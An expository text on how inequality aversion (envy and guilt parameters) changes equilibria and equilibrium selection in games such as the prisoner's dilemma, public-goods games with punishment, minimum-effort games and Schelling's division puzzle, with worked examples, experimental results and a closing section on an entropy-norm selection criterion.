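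Tossing a coin to choose the event gives both players an expected payoff of 3, but it may still fail because the outcome is unequal. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) explain this in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* by comparing the coin to a traffic light at a crossroads beside a foul-smelling chemical plant. Each driver is equally likely to get the red light, but the one who does has to sit in the smell. Once the coin has landed, the loser can either accept 1 while the other player gets 5, or leave both with nothing. The threshold for α is therefore still 1/4, or n/(M − n) if the payoffs are M and n instead of 5 and 1.

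In an experiment by Anbarcı and colleagues, a computer recommended an action to each player in six versions of the game, with thresholds ranging from 1/12 to 7/3. Subjects were more likely to disobey an unfavourable recommendation when the payoff gap was larger or when disobeying meant giving up less. Envy predicts this, but a selfish player who doubts that the other will obey has similar incentives. With payoffs of 13 and 1, insisting is worthwhile if the chance that the other player gives in is more than 1 in 14. However, subjects nearly always obeyed favourable recommendations, which counts against the selfish explanation because players had little to gain by hoping that the favoured player would give in.

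### Gaining a cooperative equilibrium

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting is dominant for selfish players, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. If the players have the same α and β, the utility game is:

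| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | S − α(T − S), T − β(T − S) |
| **Defect** | T − β(T − S), S − α(T − S) | P, P |

A player who expects the other to cooperate will also cooperate if R is at least T − β(T − S), that is, if β is at least (T − R)/(T − S). This threshold is again a ratio of money to inequality, the money gained by defecting (T − R) divided by the inequality this creates (T − S). If both players have a β above the threshold, mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium.

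Mutual defection remains a strict equilibrium whatever the parameters. Cooperating alone gives a lower material payoff than defecting and also leaves the cooperator with less than the other player, so inequality aversion makes it even less attractive. The dilemma has become a coordination game similar to the stag hunt, in which α affects how risky it is to cooperate and therefore which equilibrium is risk dominant.

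Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players have a high enough β. If only one does, the other will defect regardless, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But if the players move in turn, a second mover whose β is above the threshold will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Even a selfish first mover who knows this will cooperate, because cooperating yields R and defecting yields P. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experimental studies in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously.

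*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that varied the reward for mutual cooperation while keeping T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1. The table compares their results with the share of people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution whose β reaches the threshold.

| R | β needed | Share with that β | Subjects who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0% | 23% |
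| 4 | 0.50 | 40% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 40% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 70% | 60% |

Cooperation rises with R, as the model predicts, although it would also rise if people wanted to increase the total payoff. But the table makes the model look better than it is, because a β above the threshold is enough to make a player cooperate only if they are certain that the other player will too. If players don't know one another's parameters, they also have to consider the risk of cooperating alone.

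*Social Preferences and Cooperation* derives the condition for this case. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q should cooperate if

q × [β(T − S) − (T − R)] ≥ (1 − q) × [(P − S) + α(T − S)]

The left side is the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is the loss from cooperating with a defector, each multiplied by its probability. When R is 6, someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 cooperates only if q is at least 73%. The other types in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution need a higher q or never cooperate. But 30% of people in that distribution are selfish and always defect, so q can't be above 70%. If everyone knows the distribution, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, but 60% cooperated in the experiment.

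The distribution makes the observed cooperation harder to explain because it gives the people with the most guilt the most envy. Someone with a β of 0.6 and no envy would cooperate at a q of only 28%. Later estimates suggest that β is often larger than α, which would make the cooperation easier to explain.

With private parameters, the same game played by the same people can still have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that 30% of players are selfish and the rest have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6. When R is 6, the players who aren't selfish will cooperate if they put q at 61% or more. If they expect one another to cooperate, they put q at 70%, so they cooperate. If they expect everyone to defect, they defect too. Both outcomes are equilibria because in each case the players' expectations are correct.

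Most of *Social Preferences and Cooperation* concerns a different kind of player, who values the other player's money at a fixed rate whoever is ahead. Expecting cooperation encourages such players to cooperate only if P − S is greater than T − R, meaning that a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting on a cooperator. Multiple equilibria can then arise. If T − R is greater, expecting cooperation makes defection more tempting, and there is only one symmetric equilibrium. Inequality-averse players whose β is above the threshold become more willing to cooperate as q rises, even if P − S is not greater than T − R. No inequality-averse player cooperates with someone who is sure to defect, so universal defection is always an equilibrium.

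The paper also considers players who distrust their estimates and act on more pessimistic ones. It concludes that enough doubt can destroy cooperation even when the original estimate was right. In the example above, a player who lowered q from 70% to 60% out of caution would defect.

### Narrowing the range of divisions

Some games have so many equilibria that inequality aversion removes only the most extreme ones. For example, in Schelling's $100 puzzle with selfish players, every division that gives both something is a strict equilibrium.

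The player with the smaller share can leave both players with nothing by claiming more, just as a responder in an ultimatum game can by rejecting an offer. A division is therefore an equilibrium only if the smaller share is at least α/(1 + 2α), the lowest offer that a responder with the same α accepts. The equilibrium is strict if the smaller share is above that. The player with the larger share has no reason to deviate, since nobody with a β below 1 would discard money to reduce a lead.

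| α of both players | Smallest share that survives | Surviving divisions of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/12 | $8.33 to $91.67 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | $25 to $75 |
| 1 | 1/3 | $33.33 to $66.67 |
| 4 | 4/9 | $44.44 to $55.56 |

Schelling's example of $99 and $1 stops being an equilibrium once the poorer player's α is above about 0.01. But no finite α leaves only the equal split, so the players still have to choose among the remaining divisions. If only one player is envious, only the divisions that give that player a small share stop being equilibria. With an α of 1, that player must get at least a third but might get nearly everything.

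Limiting the possible claims can make the effect more abrupt. In Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, two players divide 10 units and may claim only 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Torsell uses one parameter for both envy and guilt. When it is 0.25, a division of 2.5 and 7.5 gives utilities of 1.25 and 6.25 and is still an equilibrium. When the parameter is between 0.5 and 1, the equal split is the only strict equilibrium.

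However, a weak equilibrium then appears in which both players claim 7.5 and get nothing. Lowering a claim to 5 wouldn't help, since the total would still be too high, and lowering it to 2.5 would leave the player too far behind the other. As in the Battle of the Sexes, envious players may both refuse to give way.

### Public goods without punishment

In a public-goods game, *n* players each have an endowment *y* and simultaneously choose how much of it to put into a common pot. Each player receives *a* dollars for every dollar in the pot, where *a* is between 1/*n* and 1. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the giver 1 − *a* dollars, while the group receives more than a dollar. Selfish players contribute nothing, although everyone would be richer if they all contributed everything. With two players who must contribute all or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

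Fehr and Schmidt describe the equilibria for inequality-averse players in their Proposition 4, which has three parts:

- Any player with a + β below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do.
- Let k be the number of such players. If k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.
- If k/(n − 1) is less than (a + β − 1)/(α + β) for every other player, there are also equilibria in which those other players all contribute the same amount, which can be anything up to y.

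A player with a + β below 1 won't contribute, because each dollar contributed loses the player 1 − a dollars and reduces guilt by at most β. The other players are willing to contribute if everyone else does, but they don't want to fall behind those who contribute nothing. In a group of four with a equal to 0.5, suppose one player is selfish and the other three have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. If the three contribute equally, any one of them can save 50 cents by contributing a dollar less. This also narrows the gap with the selfish player by a dollar, which reduces envy by the equivalent of 33 cents. But it puts the player a dollar ahead of the other two contributors, which adds guilt equivalent to 40 cents. The net gain is 43 cents, so the player will cut back. The same reasoning applies to the other two contributors and at every positive level of contribution.

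With four players and an a of 0.5, a single selfish player is enough to prevent cooperation, because k/(n − 1) is 1/3 when k is 1, which is above a/2, or 1/4. Cooperation therefore requires all four players to have a β above 0.5. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people do, so a random group of four meets this condition only 2.56% of the time.

In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt used the final round because by then subjects had had time to learn the game and had no future rounds to consider. The model explains most of these choices, but it doesn't explain why more than a quarter of subjects still contributed something.

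The a/2 rule also relies on Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is never larger than α. Without it, cooperation can survive a selfish player. For contributors with an α of 0 and a β of 0.9, the limit on k/(n − 1) in the example is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With one selfish player in a group of four, k/(n − 1) is 1/3, which is below that limit, so the other three could keep contributing.

### Public goods with punishment

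Now suppose that after seeing what everyone contributed, each player can pay c dollars, where c is less than 1, to reduce another player's payoff by a dollar. Selfish players would never pay to punish, so nobody would fear punishment, and everyone would still contribute nothing.

In Proposition 5, Fehr and Schmidt show that a few inequality-averse players can change this result. They call them "conditionally cooperative enforcers". An enforcer needs enough guilt to contribute when everyone else does, which means that a + β must be at least 1. An enforcer also needs enough envy to punish someone who doesn't contribute. If there are m enforcers and everyone else is selfish, the condition is

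c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)]

If every enforcer meets both conditions, there is an equilibrium in which all players contribute the same amount g. If a selfish player contributes less, each enforcer reduces that player's payoff by the shortfall divided by m − c. The offender then has exactly as much money as the enforcers, and less than he or she would have had by contributing g. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that it doesn't rely on any threat that a player would be unwilling to carry out.

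An experiment by Fehr and Gächter had four players, an a of 0.4 and a c of about 0.2. With these values, one enforcer is enough if their α is above 1.5 and their β is at least 0.6. Suppose a selfish player contributes 10 less than the others, and the enforcer pays 2.5 to reduce that player's payoff by 12.5. The selfish player saves 10 but loses 4 from the smaller pot and 12.5 from the punishment, ending up 6.5 worse off. The enforcer also ends up 6.5 worse off, losing 4 from the pot and paying 2.5 to punish. The other two players lose only 4 each. An enforcer with an α of 4 prefers this to remaining 10 behind the selfish player. Someone with an α of 1 would not punish alone but would with a second enforcer of the same type.

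Envy therefore makes people unwilling to contribute alongside selfish players they can't punish, but when punishment is possible, it supports cooperation by making the threat to punish selfish players believable.

The amount g can be anything from zero to the whole endowment, so enforcers create a continuum of equilibria. In the worst of them nobody contributes, just as in the game without punishment. None is fully strict, because when everyone contributes g, a player can change their plan for punishing others without affecting their own payoff.

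### How Fehr and Schmidt choose among these equilibria

Fehr and Schmidt argue that the players will contribute everything. They call full contribution the only outcome that is both symmetric and efficient, and hence a "natural focal point" even for people who choose independently. But every equilibrium in the range gives all the players equal payoffs, so only efficiency distinguishes full contribution from the others. Their argument therefore uses payoff dominance to select among equally fair outcomes.

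Their choice also assumes that the players are confident in one another. Someone who contributes everything while the others contribute little loses money and ends up with less than they do. Players can't observe anyone's α or β, so they will take that risk only if they believe that the group contains enforcers and expect the others to choose the highest contribution too.

Fehr and Schmidt's evidence depends on this choice. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, about 80% of subjects contributed everything in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61.1% of random groups of four would contain the enforcers needed to make full contribution an equilibrium, and considered the two figures roughly consistent. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium for those groups, so the comparison tests the focal-point argument as well as the utility function.

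The calculation also assumes that the people with the highest α have the highest β. Shaked objected that ultimatum data can't establish this pairing. If α and β were instead independent, with the same shares of people at each value, only about 24% of groups would contain the necessary enforcers.

Finally, the argument depends on everyone benefiting equally from the pot. If some players gain more from it than others, full contribution still produces the largest total but no longer gives everyone the same payoff. Fehr and Schmidt predict that if the differences are large enough, no amount of punishment will sustain cooperation.

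## Choosing among the equilibria that remain

A mild dislike of being behind leaves Game A with only one equilibrium, but Game B keeps both of its strict equilibria even for the most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, so we still need a selection rule for Game B. Payoff dominance and risk dominance apply to the utility game in the same way as to the money game. Either rule may select a different equilibrium than it does in the money game, though, because envy and guilt change what each player loses by leaving an equilibrium.

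### Risk dominance in Game B

If both players have the same α and β, the utility game is:

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 90 − 10α, 100 − 10β | −20α, 20 − 20β |
| **R2** | 20 − 20β, −20α | 40, 40 |

At (R1,C1), Row loses 70 − 10α + 20β by deviating alone, and Column loses 80 + 10β. At (R2,C2), each loses 40 + 20α. Envy slightly weakens the unequal equilibrium, where Row is 10 points behind. It does much more to strengthen the equal one, because a player who deviates alone from (R2,C2) gets nothing while the other gets 20.

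| α | β | Product at (R1,C1) | Product at (R2,C2) | Selected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,600 | 1,600 | 90, 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5,775 | 2,500 | 90, 100 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6,192 | 3,600 | 90, 100 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5,332 | 6,400 | 40, 40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3,612 | 14,400 | 40, 40 |

The selection changes when α reaches about 1.36 for players without guilt, or 1.73 for players with a β of 0.6. If Row is envious and Column is selfish, Row's α must be above 2.5 + β. All the average values of α in the previous sections are lower than this. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, only the 10% of people with an α of 4 are envious enough, so two of them would meet 1% of the time. The simplified distribution in their contract papers gives 40% of people an α of 2 and a β of 0.6, so two such people would meet 16% of the time. For most pairs, risk dominance still selects the unequal but richer outcome.

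Payoff dominance still favors (R1,C1). When α is 2 and β is 0.6, that equilibrium is worth 70 to Row and 94 to Column, and both prefer it to the 40 they would get at (R2,C2). Inequality aversion therefore makes Game B resemble a stag hunt, in which payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict. Harsanyi and Selten's original theory would select (R1,C1), and Harsanyi's later view would select (R2,C2). Players who end up at (R2,C2) choose it because each fears getting less than the other after a mismatch, not because they prefer the equal division itself.

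Game A shows no such reversal. If α is below 1/13, both equilibria remain, but the losses at the unequal one shrink to 5 − 65α and 65 − 65β, while the product at the equal one stays at 1,400. Altruism doesn't change the result either. If each player puts a weight of w on the other's money and 1 − w on their own, the product at the unequal equilibrium never exceeds 1,225.

### Envy favours caution and guilt favours cooperation

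The two parameters are easier to separate in a symmetric game with a cooperative equilibrium that pays each player R and a safe one that pays each player P. If the players fail to match, the one who cooperated gets S and the other gets T, which is more than S. Both equilibria are perfectly equal, so α and β matter only after a mismatch. A player who abandons cooperation gets ahead and feels guilt. A player who cooperates alone falls behind and feels envy. The deviation losses are:

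- at the cooperative equilibrium, R − T + β(T − S)
- at the safe equilibrium, P − S + α(T − S)

Since both players have the same losses, cooperation is risk dominant if the first expression is larger than the second, which means that

(β − α)(T − S) > (T − R) + (P − S)

In a prisoner's dilemma both terms on the right are positive, so the condition can hold only if β is greater than α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β never exceeds α. Enough guilt still makes mutual cooperation a strict equilibrium, but under their assumption risk dominance always selects mutual defection. Payoff dominance always selects cooperation, because R is greater than P.

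Without that assumption, cooperation can be risk dominant. In Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini's experiment, β would have to exceed α by more than 1/3 when R was 6 and by more than 1/2 when R was 5. Someone with a β of 0.6 and no envy (an α of 0) meets both conditions, but the averages from dictator games, a β of 0.387 and an α of 0.266, meet neither. Yet 60% of subjects cooperated when R was 6, so risk dominance with average parameters predicts behavior in that game poorly.

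*Playing it Safe* (2023) gives another way to understand the risk-dominant strategy in a symmetric game, as the best response for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. This fits the earlier finding that a player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 cooperates only if they put the chance that the other player will cooperate at 73% or more, and so defects at 50%.

The shortcut fails in asymmetric games. In Game A, a selfish Row who thinks each column is equally likely will play R2, which gives 90 on average instead of 75. A selfish Column with the same belief about the rows will play C1, which gives 105 instead of 92.5. They end up at (R2,C1), which is not an equilibrium, and get 70 each.

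A 1993 theorem by Carlsson and van Damme gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. Suppose each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. As *Playing it Safe* explains, when the errors become very small, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player whose reading makes one strategy dominant will play it. A player with a slightly less extreme reading knows that the other may have had the extreme one, so they play the same strategy, and the same argument then applies to less and less extreme readings. A player at the borderline thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so they give each of the other's strategies a 50% chance, as the test for risk dominance does.

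This argument doesn't carry over directly to uncertainty about envy and guilt. In the theorem, both players observe the same payoffs with some error, so each can use their own observation to estimate the other's. A player can infer much less about a stranger's dislike of inequality from their own.

### Minimum-effort games and potential

In a minimum-effort game, players work on a joint task whose value depends on whoever works least. Each player receives a dollars per unit of the lowest effort and pays c dollars per unit of their own effort, where a is greater than c. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, because a player who works harder than the others pays more without receiving more, and one who works less loses a dollars for every c dollars saved. Everyone earns more at a higher common effort, so payoff dominance selects the equilibrium with the highest effort.

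With two players, take a high and a low level of effort one unit apart. A player who alone drops to the low level loses a − c and gets ahead by c, so the total loss is a − c + βc. A player who alone rises to the high level loses c and falls behind by c, which makes a loss of c + αc. High effort is therefore risk dominant if

a > c(2 + α − β)

For selfish players this reduces to a > 2c, so if a is 1, risk dominance selects high effort when c is below 0.50. The limit falls to 0.40 with the average parameters from strategic games and rises to 0.53 with those from dictator games.

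When there are more players or more levels of effort, Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, use potential maximisation. Some games have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The rule selects the equilibrium where this function is highest. Chen and Chen use it because several simple learning processes tend to lead to that equilibrium. In two-player games with two strategies each, potential maximisation and risk dominance select the same equilibrium whenever a potential exists.

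For n selfish players, the potential of the minimum-effort game is a times the lowest effort minus c times the sum of all efforts. If everyone chooses x, this equals (a − nc)x. The rule therefore selects the highest effort if c is below a/n and the lowest if c is above it. Although each player bears only their own cost, the potential includes everyone's, which is why large groups have more trouble sustaining high effort.

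This game also has a potential function under Fehr-Schmidt preferences. The condition for high effort becomes a > nc[1 + (α − β)/2], which matches the condition above for two players.

Chen and Chen review experiments that mostly fit the rule for selfish players. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil set a at 0.2 and c at 0.1, and most subjects in groups of 14 to 16 had fallen to the lowest effort after ten rounds. Inequality aversion could not have changed the prediction of lowest effort, since even for players with no envy and a β just below 1, a would have to be above about 0.7 to change it. When c was zero, groups of the same size reached the highest effort.

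Pairs also reached the highest effort when c was 0.1, but a was then exactly 2c. In that case every common effort has the same potential for selfish players, so the rule selects none of them. If players felt slightly more guilt than envy, the rule would favour high effort. Payoff dominance also favours high effort, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two explains the result.

### Shared identity and the choice of effort

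Chen and Chen asked whether a shared identity could move people from low to high effort. In their model, a player puts weight w on the others' average payoff and 1 − w on their own. (They call this weight α, but it measures altruism.) With a set at 1, the highest cost at which the rule selects high effort is 1/[n(1 − w)], which rises with w. Inequality aversion has the same effect on this limit as a w of (β − α)/2, the average of the weights a Fehr-Schmidt player puts on the other person's payoff when ahead and when behind. If β is no greater than α, this average is zero or negative, so inequality aversion does not raise the limit.

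Chen and Chen recruited 216 subjects, nearly all of them students at the University of Michigan, for 18 sessions of 12 people. Subjects played the minimum-effort game in pairs for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time. They could choose any effort from 110 to 170, at a cost of 0.75 tokens per unit. Each player earned 42.5 tokens if both chose 170 and 27.5 if both chose 110. A player who chose 170 while the other chose 110 lost 17.5 tokens. The rule selects 110 for selfish players and 170 if w is above 1/3.

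In some sessions, subjects drew red or green cards that divided them into two groups of six. They then played only with members of their own group or only with members of the other. In the "enhanced" sessions, they first studied paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then used online chat to discuss with their own group which of the two artists had painted two other pictures. Control subjects had no groups, and those in the enhanced controls worked on the paintings alone.

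The cards alone had no significant effect. After the painting task, subjects matched within their own group chose an effort of roughly 163, compared with 139 for the controls, and all three of these sessions moved towards the highest effort. Subjects matched with the other group chose about the same effort as the controls.

The result shows that a short shared task can change which equilibrium people reach, but it is weaker evidence that the task changed their preferences. Chen and Chen estimated w from the subjects' choices and found an average of 0.83 in the enhanced own-group sessions, compared with 0.31 in the corresponding controls. Taken literally, a w of 0.83 means people valued a stranger's token almost five times as much as their own. One control session had an estimate of 0.87, although nobody in it belonged to a group. The estimates probably partly reflect subjects' confidence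 that their partners would choose high effort.

Other details point to expectations. First-round efforts in the own-group sessions did not differ significantly from those in the controls, although people who already cared more about their partners should have started with higher effort. With 36 subjects per treatment, the test may have missed a difference. Subjects who asked more questions in the chat later chose higher effort with their own group, which Chen and Chen attribute to a feeling of obligation after receiving help. They acknowledge that own-group subjects met the same five partners repeatedly, while controls had eleven possible partners.

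*Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2008) reports an earlier experiment that measured the effect of identity on envy and guilt more directly. Subjects showed 93% less envy when behind and 47% more charity when ahead if they were matched with a member of their own group rather than an outsider. Applying these changes to the average parameters from all experiments lowers α from 0.533 to 0.04 and raises β from 0.326 to 0.48. The highest cost at which a pair selects high effort then rises from 0.45 to 0.64. About three quarters of the change in β − α comes from the drop in envy. This calculation is rough, since the averages don't describe outsiders in particular. It suggests that identity could move many pairs to high effort, but not at Chen and Chen's cost of 0.75.

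### When players don't know one another's preferences

Uncertainty about preferences can sometimes leave only one equilibrium, so that no selection rule is needed. In Game A, only the equal outcome remains if more than about 62% of Rows are even mildly envious. López-Pérez and colleagues derive this by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies, those that are worse than another strategy whatever the opponent does. This eliminates R1 for the envious Rows, then C1 for all Columns, and finally R1 for the other Rows.

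The players have to know the distribution and rely on one another to reason correctly, but they don't have to find the equal outcome focal or trust anyone's goodwill. The margin is also thin, since the share in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution is only 70%.

Elimination can overrule risk dominance. López-Pérez and colleagues used this game in the same experiment:

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 190, 95 | 80, 80 |
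| **R2** | 120, 90 | 120, 100 |

In the money game, Row and Column would lose 70 and 15 by deviating from (R1,C1), and 40 and 10 by deviating from (R2,C2). The products of these losses are 1,050 and 400, so risk dominance selects (R1,C1), the very unequal outcome. But a Column with an α above about 0.16 would rather give up 15 than be 95 behind, and C2 is dominant for such a player. If more than 64% of Columns are like this, a selfish Row will play R2, and elimination leads to (R2,C2), with payoffs of 120 and 100. Fehr and Schmidt's 70% is again just above the threshold.

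If the share is too small for elimination to finish, we can apply risk dominance to the players whose choices remain open. Suppose that a share p of Columns always play C2 and everyone else is selfish. Row's loss from leaving (R1,C1) falls from 70 to 70 − 110p, while the other three losses stay the same. The more equal outcome becomes risk dominant when p exceeds about 39%. If we count everyone in the inequality-averse group as sufficiently envious, the Danish sample (37%) falls just short of this threshold and the two Swiss samples (46% and 51%) exceed it. A minority can therefore change the predicted outcome, but the prediction is sensitive to small differences between populations.

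Uncertainty can also leave more than one equilibrium. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* gives an example with altruistic players in a prisoner's dilemma where R is 1, P is 0, S is −2 and T is 2. Each player adds the other's payoff to their own, multiplied by a private weight that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, because each player prefers to do what they expect the other to do. The paper concludes that nothing in the payoffs or the distribution distinguishes the two equilibria.

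However, the equilibria differ in how well they withstand doubt. Universal defection lasts only if players are certain that everyone will defect. If they expect a share q of others to cooperate, the share who then want to cooperate is 3q/(2 + q), which is greater than q for any q between 0 and 1. An expectation of 10% would lead about 14% to cooperate, an expectation of 14% would lead about 20% to cooperate, and so on until everyone cooperates.

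In the previous section's example, by contrast, 70% of the inequality-averse players would cooperate, but only if they put the chance of cooperation at 61% or more. If they start by assuming a 50% chance, they all defect.

Repeating the game gives selfish players a reason to hide their preferences. Duffy and Muñoz-García, in *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences*, study a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds in which one player doesn't know whether the other cares about fairness. In the only kind of equilibrium they find, a selfish player cooperates at first to pass for a fair one and defects in the final round, while the uninformed player cooperates throughout. Doubt about preferences thus supports cooperation for nearly the whole game, even when the informed player is selfish.

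### The equity principle

All of these methods require a utility function. Schelling's conjecture that players coordinate on an equal division because it stands out does not.

López-Pérez and colleagues turned this conjecture into the equity principle, which selects the pure-strategy equilibrium of the money game with the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, provided there is no tie. The differences are 65 and 0 in Game A and 10 and 0 in Game B, so the principle selects (R2,C2) in both. In the third game, it selects the equilibrium with payoffs of 120 and 100, a difference of 20, over the one with payoffs of 190 and 95.

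The principle needs no estimates of α or β, but ignoring them can make its prediction wrong. It would select 40 each over 90 and 100 even if the gap between the larger payoffs were a single point. Efficiency, another rule that López-Pérez and colleagues consider, selects the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, regardless of how the players share it. Leoneti and Prataviera's entropy-norm criterion accounts for both the equality and the size of the payoffs.

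Game B is the useful test case because the equity principle selects the equilibrium that pays 40 each, while risk dominance with ordinary parameters, payoff dominance and efficiency all select the one that pays 90 and 100. In Game A, equity, efficiency and risk dominance all select (R2,C2), so we learn little about which of them players follow when they choose it.

Equity and envy also tend to favour the same equilibria in a bargaining game from *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq, 2024). A strong and a weak player each choose one of eleven levels of aggressiveness. In four of the pure-strategy equilibria, the strong player gives way and gets 35 while the weak player gets 65. In the other two, the weak player gives way and gets 13 while the strong player gets 87. The equity principle favours the 35–65 division but doesn't distinguish among the four equilibria that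 produce it.

The Fehr-Schmidt function gives a similar answer for a different reason. If both players are as aggressive as possible, the strong one gets about 6 and the weak one about 4. A weak player with an α above 1/8 prefers this to getting 13 while the strong player gets 87, but a strong player would need an α of about 1 to prefer it to getting 35 while the weak player gets 65. For values in between, only the less unequal division survives. Bigoni and colleagues also expect this division because giving way guarantees the strong player at least 35. Their subjects did tend to settle there, but all three explanations predict that, so we can't tell from it which one is right.

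### When the rules give no answer

Every rule fails to select an equilibrium in some games, often in games where another rule works well.

| Rule | Gives no answer when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | no equilibrium is better for everyone | Game A with selfish players |
| Efficiency | the largest totals are equal | Battle of the Sexes |
| Risk dominance | the products of the losses are equal | Battle of the Sexes |
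| Potential maximisation | no potential exists, or its highest value occurs at several equilibria | two-player minimum-effort game with selfish players and a = 2c |
| Elimination of dominated strategies | too few players have a dominant strategy | Game B |
| Equity principle | several equilibria have the smallest gap | stag hunt |

The equity principle cannot select among equilibria that all give the players equal payoffs, as in the minimum-effort game and the public-goods game with punishment. It also cannot select between the two equilibria in the Battle of the Sexes, because the payoff gap is the same in both. In the prisoner's dilemma, it selects mutual defection, but only because the game with monetary payoffs has no other equilibrium. If guilt makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium too, the principle cannot select between them, because the payoff gap is zero in both.

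Where equity and payoff dominance both fail, the prediction may depend entirely on the utility function. Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2018), in *Does equity induce inefficiency?*, describe a game in which three players, A, B and C, each decide whether to join a project. The equilibria are for nobody to join, for A to join alone, for A and B to join, and for everyone to join. In one version they pay:

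| Who joins | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A only | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A and B | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone | 111 | 87 | 60 |

The first two are tied under the equity principle. Payoff dominance, which requires every player to be better off, selects nothing because C always gets 60. If A and B join, C has no material reason to prefer joining or staying out, so even a slight concern about the others' payoffs determines C's choice. A Fehr-Schmidt player in C's position gets a utility of 60 − 39α by joining and 60 − 15α by staying out, and will stay out if α is above zero. A player who cares about the total payoff will join, because that gives the other two 48 more points in total.

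In a second version, the players get 62, 61 and 60 points if everyone joins, so C adds only 2 points to the others' combined payoff by joining. Envy should make C more willing to join in this more equal version, and concern for the total payoff should make C less willing. Gueye and colleagues found that people in C's role joined more often in the unequal version, as players who care about the total would.

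## Ranking strict equilibria by entropy and Euclidean norm

A group may care about both the size of the payoffs and how the players share them, but the equity principle covers only the sharing and efficiency only the size. Leoneti and Prataviera's entropy-norm criterion scores each strict equilibrium separately on the equality and the size of its payoffs, then selects the one that comes closest to having the best score on each. It works for any number of players.

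### How the criterion works

The analyst starts with a list of the strict equilibria and each player's utility at each one. The calculation then has five steps.

1. For each equilibrium, divide each player's utility by the total to get that player's share: pᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + uₙ).
2. Calculate the Shannon entropy of the shares: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
3. Calculate the Euclidean norm of the utilities: N = √(u₁² + … + uₙ²).
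4. Rescale both measures so that the lowest value on the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For entropy, this means H′ = (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin), and the norm works the same way.
5. Treat the two rescaled numbers as coordinates and measure the distance to the point (1,1): d = √[(1 − H′)² + (1 − N′)²]. The equilibrium with the smallest distance wins.

Entropy comes from information theory, where it measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Applied to players' shares of the total payoff, it is zero if one player gets everything and reaches its maximum, ln n, if all n players get the same amount. The maximum is about 0.693 for two players and 1.609 for five. Because entropy depends only on shares, an outcome that gives two players 40 each has the same entropy as one that gives them 5 each.

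The Euclidean norm distinguishes 40 each from 5 each. If we draw the two players' utilities as an arrow on a graph, the norm is the arrow's length. This meaning of "norm" is unrelated to social norms.

To see the steps at work, suppose each player in Game B has a third strategy, which gives both players nothing unless both use it. If they both use it, Row gets 60 and Column gets 20. The game now has three strict equilibria. Treating the money payoffs as utilities, we get:

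| Payoffs | Entropy | Norm | Rescaled entropy | Rescaled norm | Distance to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100 | 0.692 | 134.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 40, 40 | 0.693 | 56.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60, 20 | 0.562 | 63.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.36 |

The criterion selects the equilibrium with payoffs of 90 and 100. It has by far the largest norm, and its payoffs are almost as equal as 40 each, while a division of 60 and 20 is much less equal.

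### Five students choose a trip

Leoneti and Prataviera illustrate the criterion with five students who must agree on a trip. The game has four strict equilibria, NE1 to NE4. Their distances from the best point are about 0.27 for NE3, 0.53 for NE4, 1.00 for NE1 and 1.09 for NE2, so the criterion selects NE3, trip D.

The distances also show why NE1 and NE2 rank at the bottom. NE1 (trip B) is at or near the top for equality but has the smallest norm of the four. NE2 is the least equal and has a middling norm.

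This example doesn't show whether the criterion improves on simpler rules. Of all the equilibria, NE3 also has the largest sum of utilities and the highest utility for the worst-off student, so a rule based on either measure alone would also select trip D.

All five students in the example get a higher utility from trip D than from trip B, yet the criterion would rank the two trips equally if they were the only two equilibria. Trip D would have the larger norm and trip B the higher entropy, and each would be at a distance of 1 from the best point.

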